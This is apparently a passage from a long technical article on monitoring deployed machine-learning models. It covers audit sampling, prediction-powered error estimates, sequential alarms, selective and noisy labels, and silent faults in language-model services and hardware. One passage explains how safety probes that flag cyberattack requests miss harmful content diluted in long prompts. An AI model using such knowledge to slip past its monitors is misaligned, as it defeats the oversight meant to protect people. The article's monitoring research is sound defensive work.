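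Auditors can label a larger share of the cases that matter, as long as they record each case's chance of selection and weight the case by the inverse of that chance. Out of 100,000 payments, they might check 500 of the 1,000 with the highest scores and 500 of the other 99,000. The weights are then 2 and 198, so each fraud found in the second group counts as 198 in the estimate. This makes the estimate of missed fraud very uncertain, but without checking the second group, the auditors would have almost no evidence about it.

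An audit cannot provide labels for outcomes that have not happened yet. For example, a reviewer can re-examine an X-ray today but cannot yet know whether a new loan will be repaid.

### Correcting predicted labels with true ones

Operators can stretch a small audit by adding predicted labels, which come from another model, such as a larger one that is too slow or expensive to serve every request. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the predicted labels on 8% of 10,000 unlabelled cases. The predicted labels may be wrong, so the operator also obtains the true labels for 200 random cases. On these, the deployed model's error is 12% by the true labels and 9% by the predicted ones. The predicted labels made the error look 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is

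8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased even if the predicted labels are poor, because the audit measures how far they distort the error rate. Poor labels do make the estimate less precise. The 200 true labels alone would give an estimate of 12% with a margin of 4.5 points. Suppose that in 10 of the 200 cases, the deployed model is correct according to one kind of label and wrong according to the other. The corrected estimate then has a margin of 3.1 points, which would take about 420 true labels to match without the predicted ones. With 30 such cases, the margin is 5.4 points, and the operator would do better to ignore the predicted labels.

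A factor η controls how much the estimate relies on them:

η × 8% + (12% − η × 9%).

This gives 11% with η = 1 and 12%, the estimate from the audit alone, with η = 0. The best η depends on how closely the two kinds of error agree, which the operator can estimate from earlier batches.

### Raising an alarm as labels arrive

Checking the error after every new label leads to false alarms, as it does with drift tests. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose sequential risk monitoring, which limits false alarms however often the operator looks. The operator first picks a tolerance ε, the largest increase in error that is acceptable. The monitor raises an alarm when

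L_t > U + ε,

where U is an upper confidence limit for the reference error and L_t is a lower limit for the average error since deployment. L_t is wide enough to hold at all times together with a chosen probability. If U fails with probability at most δ_S, and L_t ever fails with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The data may drift in any way, provided the cases are independent and the loss has a maximum.

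In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 reference examples gave a U about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a measured reference error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold would be 17.5%. If the error rose permanently to 16%, the monitor would probably never raise an alarm, even though the 6-point increase exceeds the tolerance. More reference labels would bring U closer to the measured error.

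The monitor ignores harmless shifts, so it avoids many of the unnecessary alarms that drift tests cause. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier with a tolerance of 10 points. Moving the digits sideways was consistently harmful, though a person would hardly notice the change. Some more conspicuous kinds of damage were harmless.

The average since deployment reacts slowly after a long good period. If the error was 10% over the first 1,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 30%, the average takes 600 more labels to reach 17.5%, and L_t takes longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each time step and raising an alarm when any of them does, although this controls only the average time to a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detection method and shows that its expected delay is shorter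 when the loss increases more.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) put the corrected estimate into the same alarm rule. They prove the same limit on false alarms, δ_S + δ_T, however bad the predicted labels are, as long as η depends only on earlier data. They call the guarantee "assumption-free", but it requires the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step to come from the same distribution. A random audit meets this condition, but labels that customers volunteer usually don't.

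In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In one, an image classifier faced gradually increasing noise, and a larger network supplied the predicted labels. The classifier's error passed the permitted level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. In another experiment, a small language model received harder questions from step 200, and its error passed the permitted level at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530. Alarms came sooner with stronger labelling models, after an average of 509 steps with the weakest and 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest tested.

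Predicted labels thus saved the operator about 20 to 80 of the 200 or more true labels needed after the error became excessive in these tests. This saving is worthwhile if each label requires a doctor's time. However, the overall limit on false alarms was usually 25%, which many operators would find too high, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

### Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

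The sequential methods also work with labels that arrive in delayed batches, but the delay adds to the time before an alarm. A more serious problem is that good and bad outcomes often take different times to appear. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 one-year loans in January, of which 40 will default. By March, 10 have defaulted and none has reached its last payment. If the bank counts only loans with known outcomes, the default rate is 100%. If it counts all the other loans as good, the rate is 1%. To get the correct 4%, the bank has to wait until every loan's year is over, or estimate it by comparing the March figure with earlier groups at the same age.

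Some labels never arrive, because the organisation's own decisions determine who gets one. Banks see repayment only from applicants they approved, employers see performance only from people they hired, and hospitals see test results only from patients they tested. This is the selective labels problem. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study it in combination with covariate shift. If a(x) is the probability that someone with features x received a label in the reference data, each labelled case gets the weight

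[P_E(x) / P_R(x)] × [1 / a(x)].

The first factor adjusts for the new population and the second for the missing labels. The estimate is the sum of the weighted losses divided by the total number of reference cases, including the unlabelled ones.

Suppose a lender had 1,000 applicants, half with steady and half with irregular incomes. It approved 90% of the first group and 20% of the second:

| | Steady income | Irregular income |
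|---|---|---|
| Reference applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved, so labelled | 450 | 100 |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 25% |
| Share of applicants at a new branch | 30% | 70% |
| Weight of each labelled case | 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 | 1.4/0.2 = 7 |

The error rate among the 550 labelled cases is 8.6%. The weighted estimate for the new branch is (450 × 0.67 × 5% + 100 × 7 × 25%) / 1,000 = 19%. If the lender knew the total number of applicants in each group, adjusting only for the new mix would also give 19% here. But a classifier that compared the new applicants with all reference applicants would give weights of 0.6 and 1.4, and the weighted average over the labelled cases would be 11.8%, which is far too low.

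The correction assumes that the relation between features and outcomes is the same in both populations and that approval depends only on recorded features. Ulichney and Coston say that neither assumption can be tested directly from the data. The second fails if a loan officer rejected people because of interview remarks that were never entered in the database. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval. If the bank rejected everyone below a fixed score, a(x) is zero for them, and no weight can replace their missing outcomes.

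Ulichney and Coston's full estimator also predicts the model's loss from the features and combines this prediction with the weights to reduce bias. In experiments on intensive care records, it tracked the true loss more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. A lender can avoid relying on the assumptions by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approves 100 of them, 20% default, and each default costs $5,000, the labels cost $100,000, less the interest from those who repay.

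### Labels that are wrong

All of these methods treat the recorded label Y* as the truth. If a fraction r of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a model with a true error rate e has a measured error rate of

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r.

If a model's true error rate is 5% and 4% of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate is 8.6%. An operator could mistake errors made by a careless new team of labellers for a decline in the model. If the operator knows the label error rate, they can recover the model's true error rate as (8.6% − 4%) / (1 − 2 × 4%) = 5%.

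Label errors can also make a model look better than it is. Reviewers who see the model's answer before giving their own may accept it even when it is wrong. If no customer reports a fraud, it is recorded as a legitimate payment, and the model's failure to flag it counts as a correct prediction. Prediction-powered estimates inherit these errors because they use the audit labels to correct estimates based on predictions for unlabeled cases.

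Having two people label some cases independently gives an estimate of r. If each mislabels about 4% of cases at random, they will disagree on about 7.7%. Their disagreements will not reveal mistakes that both make for the same reason, such as missing a diagnosis that neither could have reached from the notes they were given.

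## Silent faults in language model services

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many companies use such models through an API, an interface through which their programs send text to a provider and receive an answer.

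The checks described so far are hard to apply to language model services. A schema can require an age to be between 13 and 110, but users may send a language model any text. A prompt also rarely has one right answer. Two good summaries of a document may have no sentence in common, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time, so one poor answer is weak evidence of a fault.

The model receives much more than the user's message. Other software adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), earlier turns of the conversation, results of any tools the model has used, and passages retrieved from documents. This assembled text is the counterpart of the recorded features X*. If part of it is missing or out of date, the rest still reads normally.

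In a language model service, the function f can also change in operation. The music service's model does a short calculation that any computer performs in much the same way. A large language model runs across many chips, and the software rearranges its calculations for speed, so the service may compute something other than f even when the input is correct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published accounts of both kinds of fault.

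### August to September 2025: faults in the model servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse. The first, a routing fault, began on 5 August by sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

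About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, during this period had at least one misrouted message. A low misrouting rate can affect this many people because each person sends many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The actual routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

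The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to numerical precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some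 steps to 32 bits for speed.

A simplified example shows how this can remove a token. In the 16-bit format, 0.4010 is rounded to 0.4004. Suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.4010, and the next step keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least 0.4010. The most likely token is stored with a probability of 0.4004, so the second step discards it.

In late August, engineers deployed new code that fixed the precision problem, and they removed the workaround. This exposed a different fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some combinations of model and batch size, the method returned completely wrong results. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a 90% probability as the next word and "Lyon" 4%, but the method drops "Paris", the software rescales the remaining 10%. The probability of "Lyon" then rises to 40%, and the sentence is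 still grammatical if "Lyon" is chosen.

The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail on one run and work on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

### March to April 2026: faults in the surrounding software

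In the second incident, the model servers worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

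The second change contained the clearest fault. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it edited a file or used a tool. To save computing, the service also caches text it has already processed, but it drops the cached copy after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the service would have to process the conversation again anyway, so engineers decided that the software would clear the old reasoning once at that point.

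Once a session had been idle for an hour, the software cleared the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. The model still had a record of its actions but not of the reasons for them. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

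The fault also kept changing the text of the conversation, so requests no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Tracking how often requests matched the cache might therefore have revealed the fault sooner than tracking any measure of answer quality.

The other two changes worked as designed, but the company had underestimated their drawbacks. In internal tests, shorter reasoning made answers much faster and only slightly worse, but users preferred the slower, better answers. The new system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in a final answer. These limits lowered performance by 3% in a later test.

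### Why the checks missed these faults

In 2025, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and early releases to small groups of users. The benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also too noisy to reveal such a small effect. If 0.8% of answers are affected, a benchmark score can fall by at most 0.8 points, but the 95% margin of error is 2.5 points for a model that scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. A benchmark also cannot detect a routing fault unless its questions go through the same routing as customers' requests.

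Releasing a change to a small group first helps only if the fault is visible in that group at that time. The routing fault became serious on 29 August, 24 days after it began, because of a traffic change that seemed unrelated to quality. Complaints rose that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. Privacy rules also limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the bad answers.

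The caching fault of 2026 passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short automated test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. When the company later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code change and the other relevant code, the reviewer found the fault when running on Opus 4.7 but not on the older Opus 4.6. This test covered only one fault, which was already known, and did not measure how many false warnings the reviewer would give on sound code.

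The system prompt had passed several weeks of tests, and only a broader set revealed the 3% loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a similar drop in success rate, such as from 80% to 77%, a team needs about 2,900 separate tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions do the same tasks.

After the first incident, Anthropic said it would run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it added a test for out-of-place characters. After the second, it said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run broad tests for every change to the system prompt and release risky changes more gradually. The first remedies mostly concerned the model servers, but the 2026 faults were in the software that prepares requests for those servers, so tests sent directly to the API would not have detected them.

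The company wrote both accounts. They are unusually detailed, and the company admits mistakes in them, but no outside party has confirmed the percentages or the causes. Apart from the 3% figure, neither account includes a measure of how much worse the affected answers were.

### One model, several implementations

Silent faults also occur in open-source software. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. In one case, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard benchmark fell by nearly 30% without any error or warning. When asked to add up a food order, the faulty version got the price of each item right but then added the wrong numbers, giving a total of $100 instead of $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found a mistake in how the software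 limited the span of text that parts of the model could use.

The team studied the 70 errors that developers had resolved. About 31% came from the serving program's general logic, 26% from how it defined or configured the model, and 25% from low-level code for particular calculations. The remaining 19% came only from rounding, which can accumulate over many layers of a network, and involved no programming mistake. Like the figures for Google's pipeline outages, these shares cover only errors that somebody noticed.

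Rounding makes it difficult to compare two implementations, because their intermediate results differ slightly even when both are correct. Ekka, the team's diagnostic tool, therefore measures the difference relative to normal rounding error. It runs a trusted reference program at both low and full precision and computes

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε),

where X_T is the output of the program under test, X_R is the reference output at low precision, Y_R is the reference output at full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If rounding alone moves the reference by 0.5 and the tested program is off by 0.6, R is 1.2 and there is little reason for concern. If R jumps to 10 at one component and stays high afterwards, that component is probably faulty.

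In tests on real errors, Ekka's first answer was right 80% of the time, and each case cost about $30 on average. Ekka needs a correct reference program, and it looks for faults in the model's calculations, so it would not have found the caching fault in Claude Code.

### Silent data corruption in hardware

Hardware faults can also cause a chip to produce a wrong result without an error signal, which is called silent data corruption. The causes include manufacturing defects, ageing components and, more rarely, radiation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain why error-correcting memory doesn't prevent it. The usual kind stores extra bits that let it correct one wrong bit and detect two, but it can miss three or more. It also protects only stored data, so it can't detect an error made during a calculation.

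Such faults are rare on any one chip but common across thousands. Google reported that silent corruption disrupted the training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks, and Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day training run, an average of one every nine days.

The harm depends on which bits change. A 16-bit number of the type used in training has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent (its scale) and seven for its digits. Changing exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), so for j = 3 the number becomes 256 times as large. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits while training a small model, only changes to exponent bits measurably affected the final result, though they injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them.

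Harmful flips of that kind may be uncommon in practice. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues, mostly at the chip maker NVIDIA, simulated permanent defects in one of the company's data-centre processors, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Exponent bits were the least likely to flip. Only 1% of the 600 million corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the special values that software checks often look for, so these checks would miss nearly all of the corruption. About half of the corrupted values were zeros, which look like ordinary values, as they do after a failed join.

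Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, tested a more sensitive detector while training two small language models. The detector does part of the calculation twice and compares the results. The part it repeats determines which earlier tokens the model attends to, and errors there leave few traces later. For the rest, it compares the size of the signal on each processor with the median on the others, which are training the same model. The researchers corrupted different numbers of values at a time, with 403 faults in each test:

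| Values corrupted at once | Detected, Llama 3.2-1B | Detected, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The detector caught every fault in the part that it calculated twice and missed many small ones elsewhere. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. A false alarm does little harm, because the software only repeats the step.

These rates cover the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, Xia and colleagues reduced the harm without detecting the faults. They temporarily multiplied all values by 2¹⁵, which sets more of the exponent bits to 1, so a bit flip usually shrinks a number instead of enlarging it. For faults affecting 10 values, this scaling alone removed about 98% of the damage to the Llama model's predictions on new text. Most of the harm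 from small faults therefore came through the backward pass, so the low detection rates in the first row matter less than they seem to.

All these results concern training or isolated calculations. An error during training can enter the model's parameters and stay there. Serving normally leaves the parameters unchanged, so a brief fault spoils only the answers in progress, though a defective chip can keep producing wrong ones. A fault can also affect many requests through shared memory, because services often store the processed form of a common opening, such as a system prompt, and reuse it. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) studies flipped bits in such a shared block and compares earlier fault studies of language models. One of those earlier studies counts how often a fault makes an otherwise correct answer wrong. Such experiments measure the effects of deliberate faults, not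 how often faults occur. Google and Meta have reported rates for training, but no comparable rate for a live service seems to be public.

### Fixed test prompts

The simplest way to monitor a service is to send it the same prompts regularly and check the answers. Engineers call these prompts a golden set. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change, that covers each main use and known failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a frozen set whenever the model, the prompt template, the retrieval method or the document collection changes. The checks look for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a missing refusal, and allow the wording to vary.

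Tests that run only when the operator changes something miss changes that the provider makes without notice. *PRISM* (2026), a design for customer-service chatbots, therefore reruns its whole test set every day and treats any new failure as a sign of drift.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested two deliberately faulty prompts on two sets of 60 support tickets. Removing key safety rules from the prompt reduced the share of answers that complied with policy by 97 percentage points on one set and 93 on the other. A subtler change, which biased where the system sent tickets, also failed the test on both sets, but on one of them compliance fell by only 2 points, or about one ticket, which chance could easily explain. The experiment shows that a small test set can catch a gross fault, but it provides little evidence about subtle ones.

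Small sets of test prompts also miss intermittent faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a run of 200 prompts has a 20% chance of containing no misrouted request, and a run of 50 has a 67% chance. Even a misrouted prompt may get an acceptable answer. Running the set every hour gives more chances to detect the fault, provided the prompts follow the same route as customers' requests and include long conversations, pauses and tool use.

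### Comparing an API with a reference model

A customer cannot look inside a provider's servers but can test whether the answers have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same API at an earlier date, and compares them using maximum mean discrepancy. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which their tokens match:

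k(y, y′) = Σ 1[y_i = y′_i], summed over all positions i.

If each word is one token, "Paris is the capital" and "Paris is a capital" match in three positions. "Yes, Paris is the capital" would match the first sentence in none, because the extra word shifts the rest by one position. Comparing texts this way is crude, but it worked better than more elaborate measures when there were few samples. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations included hidden statistical marks in the text and quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

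Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one model from one provider, in the summer of 2024. All offered versions of Meta's Llama, whose parameters are public. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own version. The most expensive single test cost 93 cents. A difference does not prove that the answers were worse. On programming tasks, larger differences correlated only moderately with larger gaps in accuracy (R² = 0.39). One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say the company did not know about the work before its release.

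Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" repeatedly, average the logarithm of each token's probability, and compare the averages from two periods. They tested this on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models and calculated what hourly monitoring would cost at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model:

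| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The team then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public parameters. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two replied that they could not give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers counted only very large jumps, so they may have missed some changes.

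The method needs output probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on one large marketplace returned. The test also cannot show whether a change came from the model, the software or the hardware, or whether it did any harm. It is sensitive enough to detect a single step of additional training, which most users would never notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) continues this work for users who have no inside access to the model.

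These tests are weakest when only some requests are affected. Chauvin and colleagues compare windows of 24 responses, so a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect an average of 0.2 responses per window, and a fault in 16% would affect only about four. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines this problem by mixing answers from the original and altered models in different proportions.

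*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to companies that resell access to well-known models and found several whose answers differed from the official ones. The paper warns that passing does not guarantee that a company is serving the model it advertises, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

### Grading a sample of live answers

Fixed prompts cannot cover everything that users ask, so operators can also have a second model grade a random sample of real answers. Suppose the grader rejects 5% of sound answers and 90% of faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, the grader's rejection rate rises only from 5% to 5.7%, and the operator needs about 8,400 graded answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 16% are faulty, the rate rises to 18.6%, and a few dozen answers are enough. Operators can use a small sample labelled by people to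 correct the grader's average error, as with other predicted labels.

Grading is easier when the right actions are known. *DragonCrawl* (2026), which uses a language model to operate and test mobile apps, compares a daily sample of runs with about 10,000 approved sequences of actions and raises an alert if accuracy falls below 95%. Most conversations have no approved sequence, and little published evidence shows how many real service faults graders catch.

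A grader or monitor is itself a model, so its accuracy can fall when its inputs change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this with monitors that detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. These monitors are probes, small classifiers that take the main model's internal calculations as input and need very little compute. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which are common in production.

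Averaging is one reason a probe can miss harmful content in a long prompt. A simple probe scores each token and flags the prompt if the average is above zero. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens with the same 50 harmful tokens, the average is about −0.9, so the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but it cost more than ten times as much. They concluded that a better design was not enough without varied training data.

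The most accurate setup in their tests used a probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones, fewer than 10% of the total, to a full language model. An operator could grade answers for quality in the same way, but they would first have to test the grader on long conversations and other inputs from the live service.

### User reports

Users noticed both Anthropic incidents before the company's tests did. They use the whole product, including its routing, history and system prompt, in ways that test designers do not foresee. But their reports are hard to interpret. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints of early August 2025 from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late that month. In 2026, it began investigating in early March and reversed the first of the three changes on 7 April. The company credits users who sent specific examples that engineers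 could reproduce.

Complaints can also have many small causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team behind OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had investigated users' complaints and attributed them to gradual changes in behaviour and several smaller faults, rather than one large problem. At least one fault remained. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, a security measure that ran each time the program started had been causing trouble since a release on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. The user reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and instructions for reproducing the fault, and a fix followed the next day.

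## Finding the cause and choosing the response

When a check fails or an accuracy estimate falls, the operator knows that something may be wrong but not how to respond. If listeners have changed their habits, the model may need new training data. If a join has failed, someone has to repair it, and retraining on its output would teach the next model the wrong meaning of a zero. Hardware faults also need repair. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, point out that retraining does not help against a defective sensor, although it may be unavoidable when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

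Automatic retraining can train the next model on faulty data before anyone finds the fault. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a Facebook app release with broken sound. The audio features become wrong for everyone who has updated the app, and the model that ranks the news feed gets worse. If the model is retrained before engineers fix the bug, it adapts to the faulty features, so its performance suffers again when the sound is fixed.

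### Tracing a fault to its source

The most commonly reported monitoring problem in the review by Naveed and colleagues is locating a fault among many connected components, which 31 of the 94 sources mention. People still do most of the investigating, although software now handles most detection and alerting. In five of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, teams had no systematic map of their systems. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting where source data entered the pipeline.

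Data lineage is a record, usually a graph, of the tables and transformations that produced each feature. Suppose the music service's model suddenly predicts twice as many cancellations. An engineer starts with the feature that has changed most, such as plays in the past 30 days, and follows the graph upstream. At each table she compares the number of rows, the share of nulls and the time of the last update with those of a normal day. When she reaches a table that looks normal, the fault probably lies between it and the abnormal table just downstream. One team in the focus groups used such a graph to find the filter that had reduced its sample size. Programs that run scheduled data jobs, such as dbt and Luigi, can draw these graphs automatically.

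A graph of tables cannot show why a particular user has a play count of zero. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a way to record the origins of individual rows, whereas some earlier tools recorded only files. With these records, the engineer could look up one user and see which listening events, if any, went into her count.

She also needs to know what changed and when. Teams in the focus groups kept old versions of their code and settings, but one participant said nobody automatically compared the dates of new versions with the dates of alerts.

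An engineer can test a suspected change by replaying logged inputs through the pipeline. If last month's raw events now produce different features than they did then, the code or its settings have changed. If they produce the same features, the cause probably lies in the newer events, which she can check by running today's events through last month's version of the pipeline. If 16 changes went live in between and one of them caused the fault, she can test the version halfway through the list, discard half the candidates, and repeat, finding the faulty change in four replays. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) describes an automated search for root causes that also uses repeated runs, along with records of where data came from.

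Replay cannot reveal a fault that occurred before the pipeline saved anything. If the app stops logging half of all plays, every version of the pipeline will compute the same low counts from the incomplete events. The engineer then needs a measurement that the fault could not have affected. For example, if the company's servers still send out as much audio as before, people are still listening.

### Dividing a loss among its causes

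Once labels have arrived, an engineer can calculate how much each kind of change contributed to a loss. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. It compares the two periods on a shared mix of inputs, S, that occur in both. Let e_R(x) and e_E(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the reference and current periods, and let a subscript on "avg" show which mix of inputs the average uses. The total change is then

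[avg_S(e_R) − avg_R(e_R)] + [avg_S(e_E) − avg_S(e_R)] + [avg_E(e_E) − avg_S(e_E)].

The middle bracket measures the effect of the changed relation, and the other two measure the effect of the changed inputs. In the earlier example, an advertising campaign and a rival's cheaper plan together raised the music service's error from 6.5% to 17%. With a shared mix of 75% long-standing and 25% recent subscribers, the brackets are 2.25, 7.5 and 0.75 points, so the campaign accounts for 3 points (2.25 + 0.75) and the rival's plan accounts for 7.5.

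This calculation is misleading if the pipeline is broken. The failed join raised the error from 14% to 50%. With a shared mix containing 40% zeros, the calculation would attribute 24 points of that increase to changed inputs and 12 to concept drift, although the customers had not changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a drop in performance among a larger set of distributions and notes that some shifts improve performance. Its method requires labels from both periods and a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables influence which.

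Decker and colleagues' method needs no current labels. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Given a cost c(x, x′) for pairing a reference record x with a current record x′, usually their squared distance, the software finds the matching π that minimises

Σ π(x, x′) c(x, x′), summed over all pairs,

subject to the condition that π accounts for every record in both batches. The matched reference records show what the current ones probably looked like before the shift. The software then gives different groups of features their earlier values and averages the effects, to estimate which features did the most harm.

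### Two estimators that fail in opposite cases

Optimal transport can also estimate a model's current performance, by giving each current record the label of the reference record it is matched with. This assumes that the shift changed the recorded inputs but not the outcomes. After the failed join, 600 customers have a recorded zero, compared with 200 before. The optimal matching pairs 200 of them with the old zeros and 400 with customers who were active, which gives the correct estimate that 20% of the 600 will leave. If those 400 customers had really stopped listening and become as likely to leave as other inactive customers, the correct figure would be 50%, but the matching would still give 20%. Importance weighting gives 50% in both cases.

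In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues measured this effect on a model that predicts cancellations. They simulated a change in behaviour by increasing the share of less active users, and a failed join by writing zeros for a random half of the rows. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, over 30 repetitions:

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
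|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimated the F1 score almost exactly after a population change, but after a failed join it was less accurate than assuming no change. Optimal transport had the opposite pattern. When both changes occurred together, last month's F1 score was a better estimate than either method produced.

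### Testing a repair on reference data

Leest and colleagues' solution is to reproduce both changes on reference data, whose labels are known. The pipeline first has to log enough about its own operation to show what has gone wrong. Their study covers six types of fault:

| Fault | What the pipeline logs | How the test reproduces the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Whether each value was missing | Remove values at the current rate and fill the gaps as the pipeline does |
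| Failed join | Whether each row found a match | Remove all the joined features together, at the current failure rate |
| Stale snapshot | Age of the snapshot | Substitute a stored snapshot of the same age |
| Lagging event stream | Length of the delay | Leave out the latest events and recompute the features |
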